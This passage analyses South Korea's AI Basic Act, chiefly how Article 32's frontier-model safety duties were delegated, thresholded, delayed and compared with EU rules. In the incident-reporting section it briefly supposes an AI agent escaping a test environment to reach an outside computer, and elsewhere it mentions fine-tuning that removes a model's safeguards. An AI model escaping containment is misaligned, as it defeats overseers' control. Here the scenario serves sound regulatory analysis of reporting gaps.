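- **Scope.** The draft added no fields to the high-impact list, although the act allowed it, and counted only a few specific cases as having a "significant impact". Lee's example of what this leaves out is the robot patrol dogs that Hyundai Steel deployed at its Dangjin plant, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers.
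- **Users of AI.** Hospitals that diagnose with AI, employers that hire with it and banks that assess loans with it would not have to explain how they use it. The draft and its accompanying rules treat them as mere "users".
- **Penalties.** The government planned to delay fines by at least a year and said it would put promotion before regulation.

Oh Byung-il, who directs the Korean campaign group Digital Justice Network, said that the act bans nothing, whereas the EU bans practices such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Korea's human rights commission also warned that the decree was unclear and would probably lead to gaps and loopholes, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

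Most of this concerns high-impact AI. None of the critics Lee cites calls for a lower compute threshold, so their criticisms are weak evidence about frontier models. The delay in fines is the exception, because it also covers frontier developers' safety duties. The government alone chose that delay, after businesses asked for more time than the roughly 13 months the National Assembly had allowed between passing the act and its start date.

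The ministry isn't to blame for everything on the list. A ban of the kind Oh wanted would need a vote in the Assembly, and the act itself caps fines at 30 million won. The Stimson Center considers that cap too low to matter to most medium-sized and large companies.

### The record of detailed statutes

Defenders of delegation reply that parliaments also let rules go out of date. Hacker's examples of drift were largely programmes that Congress had created by statute, and opponents could prevent an update just by blocking a bill. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour for more than 15 years after 2009 while prices rose by about half. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP in an act would drift as fast as one in a decree, and correcting it would take a new bill instead of a cabinet decision. On this view, the table above is an argument against fixed numbers in both acts and decrees.

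Even the Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, a critic of delegation, concedes that the "somewhat stately pace" of acts has come under strain and that Parliament would need more resources to handle more detailed bills.

Critics can answer that legislatures sometimes move fast when the public is angry. The Stimson Center recounts that in 2024, after Korean users of the messaging service Telegram had made sexual deepfakes, most of them of underage girls, the National Assembly made it a crime even to view such material. Legislators wrote that offence into the statute themselves, but they acted after the harm, and the safety duties for frontier models are meant to prevent the first serious accident.

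## The case for legal certainty, and what flexibility costs developers

Supporters and critics of delegation mostly disagree about which public body should write the safety duties, but the companies that must follow the rules often complain that officials can change them after a developer has committed to a training run and a launch date. The developer may then have to redo its documentation, hold back a product, or pay for safeguards that the final rule doesn't require. People who give most weight to this problem want either a narrow statute that specifies exactly what companies must do or no special AI statute.

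### A narrower act

ITIF argued for a narrower Korean act in September 2025, while MSIT was still drafting the decree. It first objected to the act's definition of an AI system, which covers anything AI-based that predicts, recommends or decides with some degree of "autonomy and adaptability". Many ordinary programs make predictions, and "autonomy" and "adaptability" have no clear technical meaning, so the definition could include a statistical model in a spreadsheet. ITIF would limit the definition to systems that use machine learning and work from parameters unknown to the provider or user.

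ITIF also wants the National Assembly to remove the compute threshold from Article 32, for several reasons:

- Compute measures what a developer spent on training, and says little about what happens when people use the model.
- A threshold that suits language models may miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems.
- Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, can greatly increase a model's impact for little extra compute.
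- Better chips and algorithms soon make any fixed number out of date.

In place of the threshold, Korea's AI Safety Research Institute would test models after deployment, track failures and publish its findings. For high-impact AI, each ministry would set measurable outcomes for its own sector, and companies would no longer have to file lengthy self-assessments.

These changes would make the act narrower, but not clearly more predictable. The compute threshold is the only part of Article 32 that a developer can check before it starts training. With testing after deployment, the developer would learn its obligations only once the model is in use, which is too late if the model can help someone attack a power grid. Ministries that set outcomes would also be using delegated power. ITIF asks MSIT to settle several points by decree, including what data an inspector may demand, so it seems to object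 less to delegation than to what Korea has chosen to regulate.

### General law instead of AI statutes

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, goes much further in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Dickinson thinks the common law, which judges build up case by case, can already deal with most of what AI will bring. Tort law compensates people for harm, contract law enforces agreements, and criminal law punishes fraud whatever tool the fraudster used. Companies have known these rules for generations. Dickinson therefore thinks legal change in response to new technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

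Dickinson supports this with history and with theories of how governments work. He finds that people have greeted new technologies, from the printing press to deepfakes, with wonder, then fear, then legislation. Legislators and officials can't gather the detailed, fast-changing knowledge that good technical rules require, so they commit to answers before the questions are settled. Like critics of ministerial discretion, Dickinson cites Olson and Stigler, but he applies their theories to legislatures as well as agencies and expects large technology companies to shape the rules either one writes.

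His most direct challenge to framework statutes concerns "ossification". Lawmakers and courts add so many procedural steps to rulemaking that agencies stop updating their rules and turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to check. If this is right, delegated rules may be neither flexible nor certain. But he describes a problem in American administrative law. Korea doesn't yet seem to have this problem, since MSIT took about four months to finalize its draft decree.

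Korea and Japan have civil codes, so the argument there would rest on the codes' general liability provisions. These are stable, but they don't specify which tests a frontier developer should run. A duty of reasonable care is about as vague as the broad principles that Schuett and colleagues favour, and a judge would decide what it requires only after someone had been hurt.

Liability also deters a company only up to what it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could cause an accident that costs $500 billion. The developer can lose at most a tenth of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. Fault may also be hard to prove. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* ("How far does high-impact AI extend?"), reports on a November 2026 seminar. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said there that when an AI agent makes and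 carries out many decisions in a short time, it is difficult to find the step that went wrong. He wanted companies to keep records from which investigators could reconstruct an accident. He also warned against adding rules without first assessing their costs and benefits. Dickinson's argument works best for harms such as defamation or ordinary fraud, where victims can sue and defendants can pay.

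### A fine-tuned model at the threshold

In August 2026 MSIT consulted on a draft notice about how companies should carry out their Article 32 duties. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry to defer the notice and identified its unclear points in *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). The draft applies the duties to the developer of a model that meets the threshold and to any company whose "substantial modification" brings a model within scope. All training-related computation counts towards the threshold, including data preparation and fine-tuning.

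Suppose company A trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and licenses it to company B, which fine-tunes it for engineering work with another 1.2 × 10^25:

9 × 10^25 + 1.2 × 10^25 = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP

The total is 2 per cent above the Korean threshold. If the modification is substantial and the model meets Article 32's other two conditions, on state-of-the-art technology and serious risk, all of the article's duties apply to B. It must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life cycle, set up a system for handling incidents, and report to MSIT. A did 88 per cent of the computation but has no duties under Article 32, because its model stays below the threshold. Yet, as BSA points out, fine-tuning a model doesn't give B access to A's training data, test results or list of known weaknesses.

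B can't be sure that it is covered, either. The draft doesn't define "substantial modification". It also lets companies leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's capabilities, without defining that term. If B could exclude a little over a sixth of its own computation, or a little over 2 per cent of A's, the total would drop below 10^26. Failed experiments might account for that much. The draft also doesn't settle whether the duties attach to the model or to the product built around it. The method of measurement may matter too. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* notes that MSIT's 2025 draft guidelines included several ways to calculate cumulative compute, and two estimates of the same training run could easily differ by 2 per cent.

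The European Commission (2025) dealt with the same problem in its guidelines on general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of A's compute is 3 × 10^25, and B used far less than that. A's training compute is also nine times the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. In the EU the duties would therefore normally stay with A, while the Korean draft puts them on B.

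The result changes if A keeps its compute secret and B cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then replace the original compute with the EU threshold of 10^25, a third of which is about 3.3 × 10^24. B has used more than three times that amount, so it would also become a provider and have to notify the Commission.

| Training compute | Korean draft notice | EU guidelines |
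|---|---|---|
| A: 9 × 10^25; B: 1.2 × 10^25 | B owes the full duties, A none | A owes the duties, B none |
| The same, but B can't know or estimate A's figure | B owes the full duties, perhaps without realising it | A owes duties for the base model, B for the modified one |
| A: 9 × 10^25; B: 4 × 10^25 | B owes the full duties, A none | A owes duties for the base model, B for the modified one |
| A: 1.1 × 10^26; B: 1.2 × 10^25 | A owes the duties; B apparently owes none | A owes the duties, B none |

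The table assumes that B's modification is substantial, that every operation counts and that the models meet Korea's other conditions.

B is unlikely to be a small company. Its fine-tuning would take about 8 million chip-hours on the chip used as an illustration earlier, which sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $17 million. But if A had stopped at 9.99 × 10^25 FLOP, another 10^23 would bring the model within scope for about $140,000, which a small company could afford. Schuett and colleagues thought frontier developers could cope with uncertain law because they are few and rich, but the companies that adapt their models may not be few or rich.

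The one-third rule is easier to apply than the Korean draft, but it may be too lenient. If ITIF is right that a little fine-tuning can greatly increase a model's impact, a company could remove a model's safeguards with 1 per cent of the original compute and stay far below the threshold. Officials could still treat that company as a provider, because the Commission calls the rule "indicative" and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This discretion protects the public better but gives the company less certainty.

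The EU's rule also comes from officials, since the AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Korea could adopt a similar ratio in its notice without going back to the National Assembly.

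### What Korean companies find unclear

MSIT's help desk for companies with questions about the act had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, according to the Electronic Times article *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* ("'Gaps in interpretation' throughout the AI Basic Act") (조, 2026). Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117 were about the test for high-impact AI. The other 132 covered all remaining topics, including any queries about frontier safety.

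Many of the transparency questions concern labels on AI-generated content. MSIT's guidelines let companies use invisible marks, such as machine-readable metadata, but companies that do so must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. The act doesn't distinguish between visible and invisible marks. One lawyer told the newspaper that the labelling duty should fall on model developers, who have the technical means to add invisible marks. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, had asked for roughly the opposite. It wanted deployers to carry the transparency duties because developers often can't see how customers present a model's output. Either change would make the law clearer but shift compliance costs to someone else.

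Companies also disagree about who counts as an "AI business operator", the act's term for those who owe its duties. At the November seminar, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that screens loan applications with AI it built itself. Because the bank provides loans and uses the AI only internally, it might argue that it doesn't "provide" AI and owes no duties, 김 reports. The applicant might then never learn that AI had assessed the loan. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but didn't say the reading was correct.

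Kang was talking about banks, but the word "provide" could also matter for frontier safety. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research could try the same argument. The EU guidelines partly close this gap. They treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The bank's model would clearly qualify if it were general-purpose, but a model that a laboratory uses only for research might not.

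The help-desk figures are weak evidence about frontier duties. Very few companies train models near 10^26 FLOP, and those that do can take their questions to the ministry through their own lawyers, so a small number of help-desk queries about Article 32 would not mean that companies find it clear. The figures also don't show that delegation caused the confusion, since any new law produces questions and we have no matching count for a more detailed statute.

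The draft notices are better evidence. The 2025 draft gave companies seven days to report a serious incident, according to Baker Botts, while the 2026 version requires a first report within 24 hours. A company that had built its procedures around the earlier draft would have to rebuild them. In March 2026 MSIT set up a working group to review the act. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right test and who should bear the duties, so frontier developers can't be sure even of the basic design of Article 32.

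For now, this uncertainty probably does developers little harm in Korea. The maximum fine is about $20,000, and MSIT is mostly not imposing fines yet. An order to suspend a service would be far more serious. The case for certainty will be stronger if Korea raises its penalties, as critics of the act want.

### Making delegated rules easier to predict

Supporters of delegation can offer companies several kinds of protection without giving up the power to change the rules.

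One option is a safe harbour, which treats a company as compliant if it takes specified steps. The EU's code of practice works in a similar way. According to the European Commission, the AI Office promised that for the first year from August 2025 it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. In the fine-tuning case, Korea could limit B's duties to the risks created by B's own modification, as BSA proposes. That would be fair to B, but nobody would have to assess the rest of the model unless the notice also placed some duty on A. A safe harbour can also become outdated if officials don't update the list of steps as models change.

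Companies can also ask for a decision in advance. Korea has a procedure for this, though it covers high-impact AI rather than frontier models. Under the draft decree that ITIF examined, MSIT has 30 days to answer, with more time for complex cases, and a company can ask it to reconsider. ITIF notes that neither the act nor the draft makes clear whether a company must repeat its assessment after a major update. For frontier models, an answer would be most useful before training starts. The EU guidelines ask developers to estimate their compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. In that notification, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models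 under AI Act*, the AI Office relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails. Such discussions can settle doubts quickly for the companies involved, though competitors and the public may never learn what the officials said.

Defenders of delegation also point out that detailed statutes change. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI because the technical standards and other support that companies needed were not ready (Mayer Brown, 2026). Companies that had prepared for the original dates had spent money earlier than necessary. Korea's National Assembly amended its AI act on 30 December 2025, about three weeks before the act was due to take effect. Some of the amendments had to wait until July 2026 for a revised decree, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's note on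 the revision. The amendments dealt largely with promoting and supporting the use of AI, so they did little to unsettle frontier developers, but they show that putting a rule in an act doesn't guarantee it will be stable.

Fixed review dates would address developers' planning problem more directly. A government could revise the threshold once a year, announce the new figure six months ahead and exempt training runs that had already begun. The EU has a similar transition for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. Such an exemption is risky for frontier safety. If the government lowers the threshold because it has learned that smaller models are dangerous, the exempt runs may produce those models. Developers could also rush to start training before the change. A narrower exemption might spare them penalties for decisions they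 had already made, but still require them to test the finished model before release.

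## Whether Korea has used its delegated powers to tighten frontier rules

Korea is the best test so far of the arguments about delegation, because its cabinet and its science ministry (MSIT) have held binding powers over frontier models since 22 January 2026. In late August the compute threshold was still 10^26 FLOP, and MSIT was consulting on a second draft of the detailed safety rules, having never put the first into force.

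### What Article 32 requires

According to BSA's summary, Article 32 requires the company responsible for a covered system to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life cycle, and to set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The company must also submit the results to the minister, who sets the methods by notice.

The article covers a system only if it meets all of these conditions:

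- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP;
- its developer built it, and its operator runs it, with the most advanced AI technology;
- it poses a risk of wide and significant impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

BSA places all three conditions, on compute, technology and risk, in the enforcement decree. If that is right, the cabinet narrowed the duty by adding the conditions on technology and risk, and it could delete them without a vote in the National Assembly. Deleting them would make the duty much easier to apply, because a developer can estimate its compute but can always argue that a competitor's technology is more advanced. The risk condition is also circular, since a company has to assess its model's risks to find out whether the law requires it to assess them.

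None of the three tasks requires a developer to let outsiders test its model, wait for approval before release, or hold back a model it assesses as dangerous. The ministry might not see the developer's assessment until after release. According to Baker Botts, the first draft notice would require a company to submit its results within three months of "confirmation", which apparently means confirmation that the law covers the system. The company would report again within a month of a material change or a new risk, and otherwise once a year.

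### Who can change which rule

MSIT can make some changes alone, but others need the cabinet or the Assembly. The times below come from the quickest recent examples, or are estimates where Korea has no good example yet. The legal minimum may be shorter.

| Change | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Start investigating companies, or end the grace period for fines | MSIT | Apparently at once |
| Explain how to count compute or assess a risk | MSIT, by guideline | Possibly days |
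| Set binding methods, define an incident, shorten reporting deadlines | MSIT, by notice | Probably one to two months |
| Lower the compute threshold, or drop the conditions on technology and risk | The cabinet and the president, by decree | About two months |
| Raise the cap on fines, require a licence, or cover models by danger instead of compute | The National Assembly, by act | 23 days from final vote to start, plus the time needed to pass the bill |

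The figures for the decree and the act come from dates Shin & Kim give for the 2026 revisions. The Assembly passed the amendments on 30 December 2025, and the parts that needed no decree took effect on 22 January 2026. MSIT published a draft decree for the amendments on 21 May, took comments until 19 June and planned to bring it into force on 21 July.

Suppose MSIT learns tomorrow that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can help users attack power stations. It could publish a warning this week, but Article 32 doesn't cover the model, so the ministry couldn't demand a risk assessment under it. The cabinet could halve the threshold in about two months. If the developer then argued that its technology was no longer the most advanced, the cabinet would also have to change that condition, which it could do in the same decree. This is much faster than passing the original act, and roughly what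 supporters of delegation promise.

### What happened between 2024 and 2026

| Date | Event | Effect on frontier duties |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | The Assembly passes the act | Creates Article 32 |
| 8 September 2025 | MSIT releases the draft decree | Proposes the 10^26 threshold |
| 17 September 2025 | MSIT releases the first draft safety notice | Proposes methods and reporting dates |
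| 12 November to 22 December 2025 | Public comment on an updated draft decree | Confirms a grace period of at least a year |
| 22 January 2026 | The act and decree take effect | Duties begin, with guidelines but no binding notice |
| March 2026 | MSIT launches a working group to improve the act | Reopens the design of Article 32 |
| 21 July 2026 | Planned start of the remaining amendments and the revised decree | None |
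| August 2026 | MSIT consults on a second draft safety notice | Proposes faster incident reports |

According to the Stimson Center, MSIT had planned to publish its draft decree by the end of June 2025, but it missed that date by more than two months. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the first package of rules came out of more than 70 consultations and emphasized promoting industry over regulating it. Public comment on the decree stayed open until 22 December, as Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported, and the cabinet finished the decree just in time for the act to take effect.

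MSIT did not issue the safety notice by the start date. On 22 January it instead issued non-binding guidelines on Article 32, which explain how to decide whether a system is covered, identify foreseeable risks, monitor them and report incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* describes them as a reference that officials may revise as law, technology or risks change. Seven months later, BSA still listed only the act, the decree and non-binding guidelines as the rules in place on frontier safety.

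Shin & Kim's summary of the July revision to the decree contains nothing on frontier models. The revision covers public purchasing of AI products, help with the cost of AI services, venture funding and the founding of research institutes. It also adds jobseekers, farmers and others to the groups that the government must consult because they have difficulty using AI. MSIT planned to take the revision from draft to law in two months, while the safety notice was still a draft 11 months after it was first published.

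This doesn't prove that officials care only about promotion. The amended act set 21 July as the start date for its new provisions, so MSIT had to have the decree ready by then. The act's own start date did not put MSIT under the same pressure to issue the safety notice, perhaps because the guidelines could take its place.

### Faster incident reports

The August draft is the clearest sign that the ministry is willing to tighten the rules. It would require developers to report a safety incident in three stages. A developer would have to file a first report within 24 hours of learning of the incident, and a report on its initial response within seven days of the first report. Within 15 days of the first report, it would also have to explain the cause and the scale of harm, show how it had dealt with any remaining risk, and set out a plan to prevent a repetition.

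The 24-hour deadline, down from seven days in the first draft, would also be shorter than most foreign deadlines. In BSA's comparison, California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days, or ten if someone may have died, or two for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Korean draft would apply the 24-hour limit to every reportable incident.

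MSIT also seems to have widened the definition of risk. Bae, Kim & Lee report that the 2025 draft counted only technically foreseeable risks. The 2026 definition, as BSA quotes it, has no such limit and covers both the likelihood and severity of harm to a person's life, body or fundamental rights. This matters for frontier models because their developers may not foresee what a new model can do.

The duty to report still has a large gap. The draft defines an incident as a case in which a risk "is actually realized", or serious harm to public safety arises, because of a malfunction or similar cause. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and reaches an outside computer, but engineers stop it before it does any damage. The ministry would want to know, because the next escape could be worse. But the developer could argue that no risk had been realised. It's also unclear whether a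 criminal's successful use of a properly working model would count as a similar cause.

BSA wants a narrower definition, limited to harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage, and a reporting deadline that runs only from when a company has confirmed the incident. It argues that a broad duty would make serious cases harder to find among minor ones and give companies a reason to assess fewer risks. The second danger is real because the draft ties incidents to risks. A separate duty to report near misses would reduce that danger better than BSA's list of completed harms, under which the ministry would learn about dangerous models only after they had caused harm.

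It is unclear whether MSIT has adopted the notice since August. If it has, companies whose models Article 32 covers must meet the notice's reporting deadlines. Otherwise, the notice is still a draft and has not tightened the rules.

### Whether any model meets the threshold

The rules would have little effect if no model were large enough to fall under them. When the act took effect, officials believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) in the Korea Herald. Four months earlier, they had also believed that no model met the compute threshold.

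Epoch AI's estimates, however, put GPT-4.5's training compute at 3.8 times the threshold and Grok 4's at five times. Outside estimates can be badly wrong because developers publish few details, but Epoch AI seems unlikely to have overstated both models' compute by that much.

The official statement could still be right. In January officials spoke of the criteria as a whole, so they may have accepted that some models passed 10^26 FLOP but concluded that none met the conditions on technology and risk. GPT-4.5 was almost a year old by then and arguably no longer among the most advanced models, but it's harder to say this of every large model on the market. To exclude them all on the risk condition, the ministry would have to believe that no frontier model posed a risk of wide and significant harm, and the safety duty would then have little practical effect.

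The statement also looks out of date. If the largest training runs have kept growing about fivefold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, 50 times the Korean threshold. This extrapolation is no substitute for a developer's records. The ministry could ask for those records, but it has generally chosen not to investigate during the grace period.

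In practice, Korea could tighten its rules for today's largest models without lowering Article 32's threshold. MSIT needs to decide which models already meet the article's conditions and tell their developers. A lower threshold would matter more for the problem of drift, where smaller, efficient models match last year's leaders.

### Fines, orders and the grace period

If a company ignores Article 32, MSIT must first find the breach and order the company to correct it. The ministry can impose a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,300) only if the company defies that order. Jie describes this as the act's general rule, but Bae, Kim & Lee list two breaches that can lead to a fine without a defied order, neither of which concerns frontier safety as such. They are failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and failing to appoint a domestic representative when the act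 requires one.

The fine is very small compared with the cost of a frontier model. At the chip speed and hourly price assumed in the fine-tuning example, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, about 7,000 times the maximum fine. A company would comply for other reasons, such as to protect its reputation or because MSIT can also order it to suspend a service.

Since most frontier developers are foreign, the ministry also needs someone in Korea to respond to its orders. The September 2025 draft decree required an overseas company to name a local representative if its annual sales exceeded 1 trillion won or its sales of AI services exceeded 10 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The largest developers should easily exceed the first threshold.

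The grace period became more lenient between its announcement and its start. In September 2025 MSIT said it would impose no fines for at least a year but could still investigate companies and issue corrective orders, Asia Business Daily reported. By January 2026, according to Jie, MSIT had also ruled out investigations and sanctions and would rely on advice and education. The exception for serious harm, such as loss of life, also covers human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration.

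Suspending investigations matters more than delaying fines. A delay in fines alone would have spared developers at most $20,300, and MSIT could still have examined their risk assessments and ordered improvements. Without investigations, the ministry has no regular way to learn whether a company has assessed its model. The exception for loss of life comes too late for rules meant to prevent a first serious accident. The government made this change without a vote in the Assembly.

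The government can extend the grace period in the same way. Officials told reporters in January that they might do so depending on international standards and market conditions, neither of which concerns how dangerous the models have become. The Stimson Center recommends a phased timetable for enforcement and higher penalties instead of an extension.

### Bills to tighten the act

Members of the Assembly have been more active than the cabinet. They introduced nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* ("From managing high-risk AI to easing labels") (안, 2026). By 7 August, seven had gone to the science committee and two were still open for public comment.

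On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed the bill that bears most directly on frontier models. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, and would set up a government-wide response to AI cyber threats. A bulletin by the law firm Shin & Kim (법무법인 세종, 2026) reproduces the bill's stated reasons, which cite cyberattacks, mass disinformation and breaches of important national data.

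According to those reasons, the act contains only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks a proper safety system for high-risk models. Article 32 is supposed to be such a system. Kim and his colleagues may have overlooked it or considered it too weak to mention. Their bill would add a new Article 33-2 to the rules on high-impact AI and two items to the duties there.

Because Article 32 starts from training compute, the cabinet can't easily use a decree to cover a small model that testers have found dangerous. Under Kim's bill, the minister could designate such a model, or one that somebody had made dangerous by fine-tuning it. But if MSIT designated no models, the new article would achieve no more than Article 32 has.

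Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party and 11 colleagues had proposed a more specific rule on 25 June. It would require businesses to define in advance what an AI agent may do and to manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. MSIT might be able to require something similar by notice for systems under Article 32, as a method of reducing risk, but the Assembly would have to legislate to cover the many agents below the threshold. Chae Hyun-il, also of the Democratic Party, proposed security reviews and access controls for AI in public institutions.

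Other bills would loosen the act or clarify it for companies. One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the duty to label AI-generated content. Another would confirm that developers may train on data that isn't personal. An Assembly official told 안 that more amendments were likely as problems emerged in practice. Legislators from both main parties noticed gaps in safety within seven months of the act taking effect, but the nine bills together don't show a general turn towards stricter rules.

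### The ministry's priorities

In September, Bae Kyung-hoon, the MSIT minister and a deputy prime minister, rejected an AI slowdown. He argued on social media that moderating the pace is a different matter for a country that is catching up than for a leading one, and that Korea had no room to slow down, as reported by 박 (2026) in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* ("Deputy Prime Minister Bae: 'No' to slowing AI"). He also called for brakes that work and preferred to speak of responsibility for speed.

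Bae's position doesn't rule out a stricter Article 32, because regulating development is different from slowing it. A country with few frontier developers could demand more from foreign ones without doing much harm to its own research. But MSIT is also funding Korean foundation models and wants a national frontier model. If that model passes 10^26 FLOP, the ministry will have to supervise a project whose success it has promised, and any strict rule it writes now for foreign developers would apply to that project too.

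The ministry's budget plan for 2027 sets aside 6.149 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to one. The Democratic Party legislator Lee Ju-hee obtained the figures, and 박 (2026) reported them in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* ("Safety budget 224 times smaller"). In 2024 the ratio was 36 to one. Under the plan, safety spending would grow by 36 per cent from 2026, while spending on performance and infrastructure would more than double.

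The ratio somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because hardware is expensive and testing a model costs far less than building one. The ratio would still be about 84 to one if it excluded a single 3.85 trillion won project to buy graphics processors. The more informative figure is the sum itself, about $18.5 million, which also has to pay for work on deepfakes and ethics. To check several frontier developers' risk assessments, a ministry would need to hire specialists whom those developers pay very well.

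Since September the government has announced more safety planning. MSIT set up a working group with industry to draft a national master plan, as 이데일리's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026) ("National AI safety master plan gathers pace") reported on 30 September. The plan was presented both as a response to fast-changing threats and as part of Korea's aim to become one of the top three AI powers. The ministry was also revising its guideline on high-impact AI to clarify companies' duties, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026) ("'AI responsibility' for harm to life and safety"). That revision could help hospitals or banks, but high-impact AI is a different category from frontier models.

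Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, said on 6 November that the government would put the AI Basic Act at the centre and set a direction for ministries to follow when they make or amend their own laws. 조 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* ("Vice-chair Ha Jung-woo: more consistent legislation across ministries"), quotes him as wanting predictability for companies and peace of mind for citizens. A shared direction might stop ministries from issuing conflicting rules. It would also make a weak Article 32 matter more, because other ministries would be building on it.

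### The change of president

The Assembly passed the act in the turmoil after it impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol. Lee Jae-myung won the June 2025 election, so the cabinet that approved the decree was not in office when the act passed. If framework statutes leave safety vulnerable to changes of government, one would expect to see the effect in Korea.

Policy shows little sign of having changed when Lee's government replaced Yoon's. MSIT published no draft threshold under Yoon, so nobody can show that Lee's government raised or lowered it. The election may have delayed the draft decree by a few months, since the missed deadline fell in the same month, but that link is a guess. Lee's government chose the grace period and then widened it, but Yoon's might have done the same, because businesses were already asking for more time and the act had promoted industry from the start.

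Lee's own programme continued in that direction. *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* ("Trends in government support for AI"; 김, 2026) lists five tasks on AI among the 123 national tasks that his government adopted in September 2025. They include computing infrastructure, leading technology and making Korea the country that uses AI best. Safety is one item within a task on an "AI basic society". The government's AI action plan of February 2026 names 12 strategic fields, including regulatory innovation, but none has safety in its title.

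Korea has not yet been a test of the fear that a new government will undo its predecessor's safety rules, because both governments put growth first and there were no strict frontier rules to undo.

### Law or policy

By early December 2026 the government had loosened enforcement, proposed one substantial tightening and left its other main powers over frontier models unused. Limits in the law explain only part of this. The act sets the 30 million won cap on fines, so MSIT can't raise it. The Assembly would also have to legislate to require a licence for dangerous models or to allow them to be designated regardless of their compute. These limits make Article 32 weaker than a strict regulator would like.

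They didn't prevent the government from using the powers it already had. MSIT could have issued a binding notice by January 2026 and kept the power to investigate that it described in September 2025. The cabinet could have left out the conditions on technology and risk, or reconsidered them when it revised the decree in the summer. The ministry could have asked the developers of the largest models for their compute figures. None of these steps required a new act, and policy better explains why the government didn't take them.

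Korea's record so far therefore supports the critics of ministerial discretion, but eleven months is a short trial. A new regulator may reasonably prefer advice to orders at first, and waiting for the working group could spare companies from preparing for rules that soon change. Schuett and colleagues would also begin with broad principles, but they would combine them with close supervision, which the grace period removed.

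The August draft also counts against the strongest version of the critics' case. Its 24-hour deadline is stricter than the first draft's deadline and most of the foreign rules BSA cites, and MSIT proposed it without waiting for the Assembly. If the ministry adopts that deadline and begins investigations when the minimum grace period ends on 22 January 2027, it will have tightened the rules within about a year of the act taking effect. Compliance with even a strict notice will be largely voluntary if the ministry extends the grace period.

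## How industry shaped the Korean and Japanese implementing rules

Companies had several chances to influence Korea's grace period and its unfinished safety notice. MSIT asked for their views before it published a draft, again while the draft was open for comment, and again after the act took effect. The ministry then did some of what they requested, but it had wanted light regulation from the start, so this doesn't prove that lobbying worked.

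### How Korea consults

In January 2025 MSIT announced six task-force teams to prepare the decree, the safety notice and four guidelines, according to MLex's *South Korea AI law to take effect in January 2026* (2025). By September more than 80 private-sector experts had taken part in 74 meetings, an official said in Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. "Private-sector" probably means anyone outside government, so the figure doesn't show how many worked for companies.

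The ministry needed outside help with the decree. In April 2025 a single official was writing it with a lawyer's assistance, according to a technology company executive quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law*. Only 45 people in the ministry worked on AI policy. An official so short of help will welcome ready-made wording, and companies can afford to supply it. KOSA, the software industry association, opened its own channel to collect opinions on the decree, according to Venture Square's *Korea Software Industry Association Opens 'AI Basic Law Subordinate Law Opinion Collection'*.

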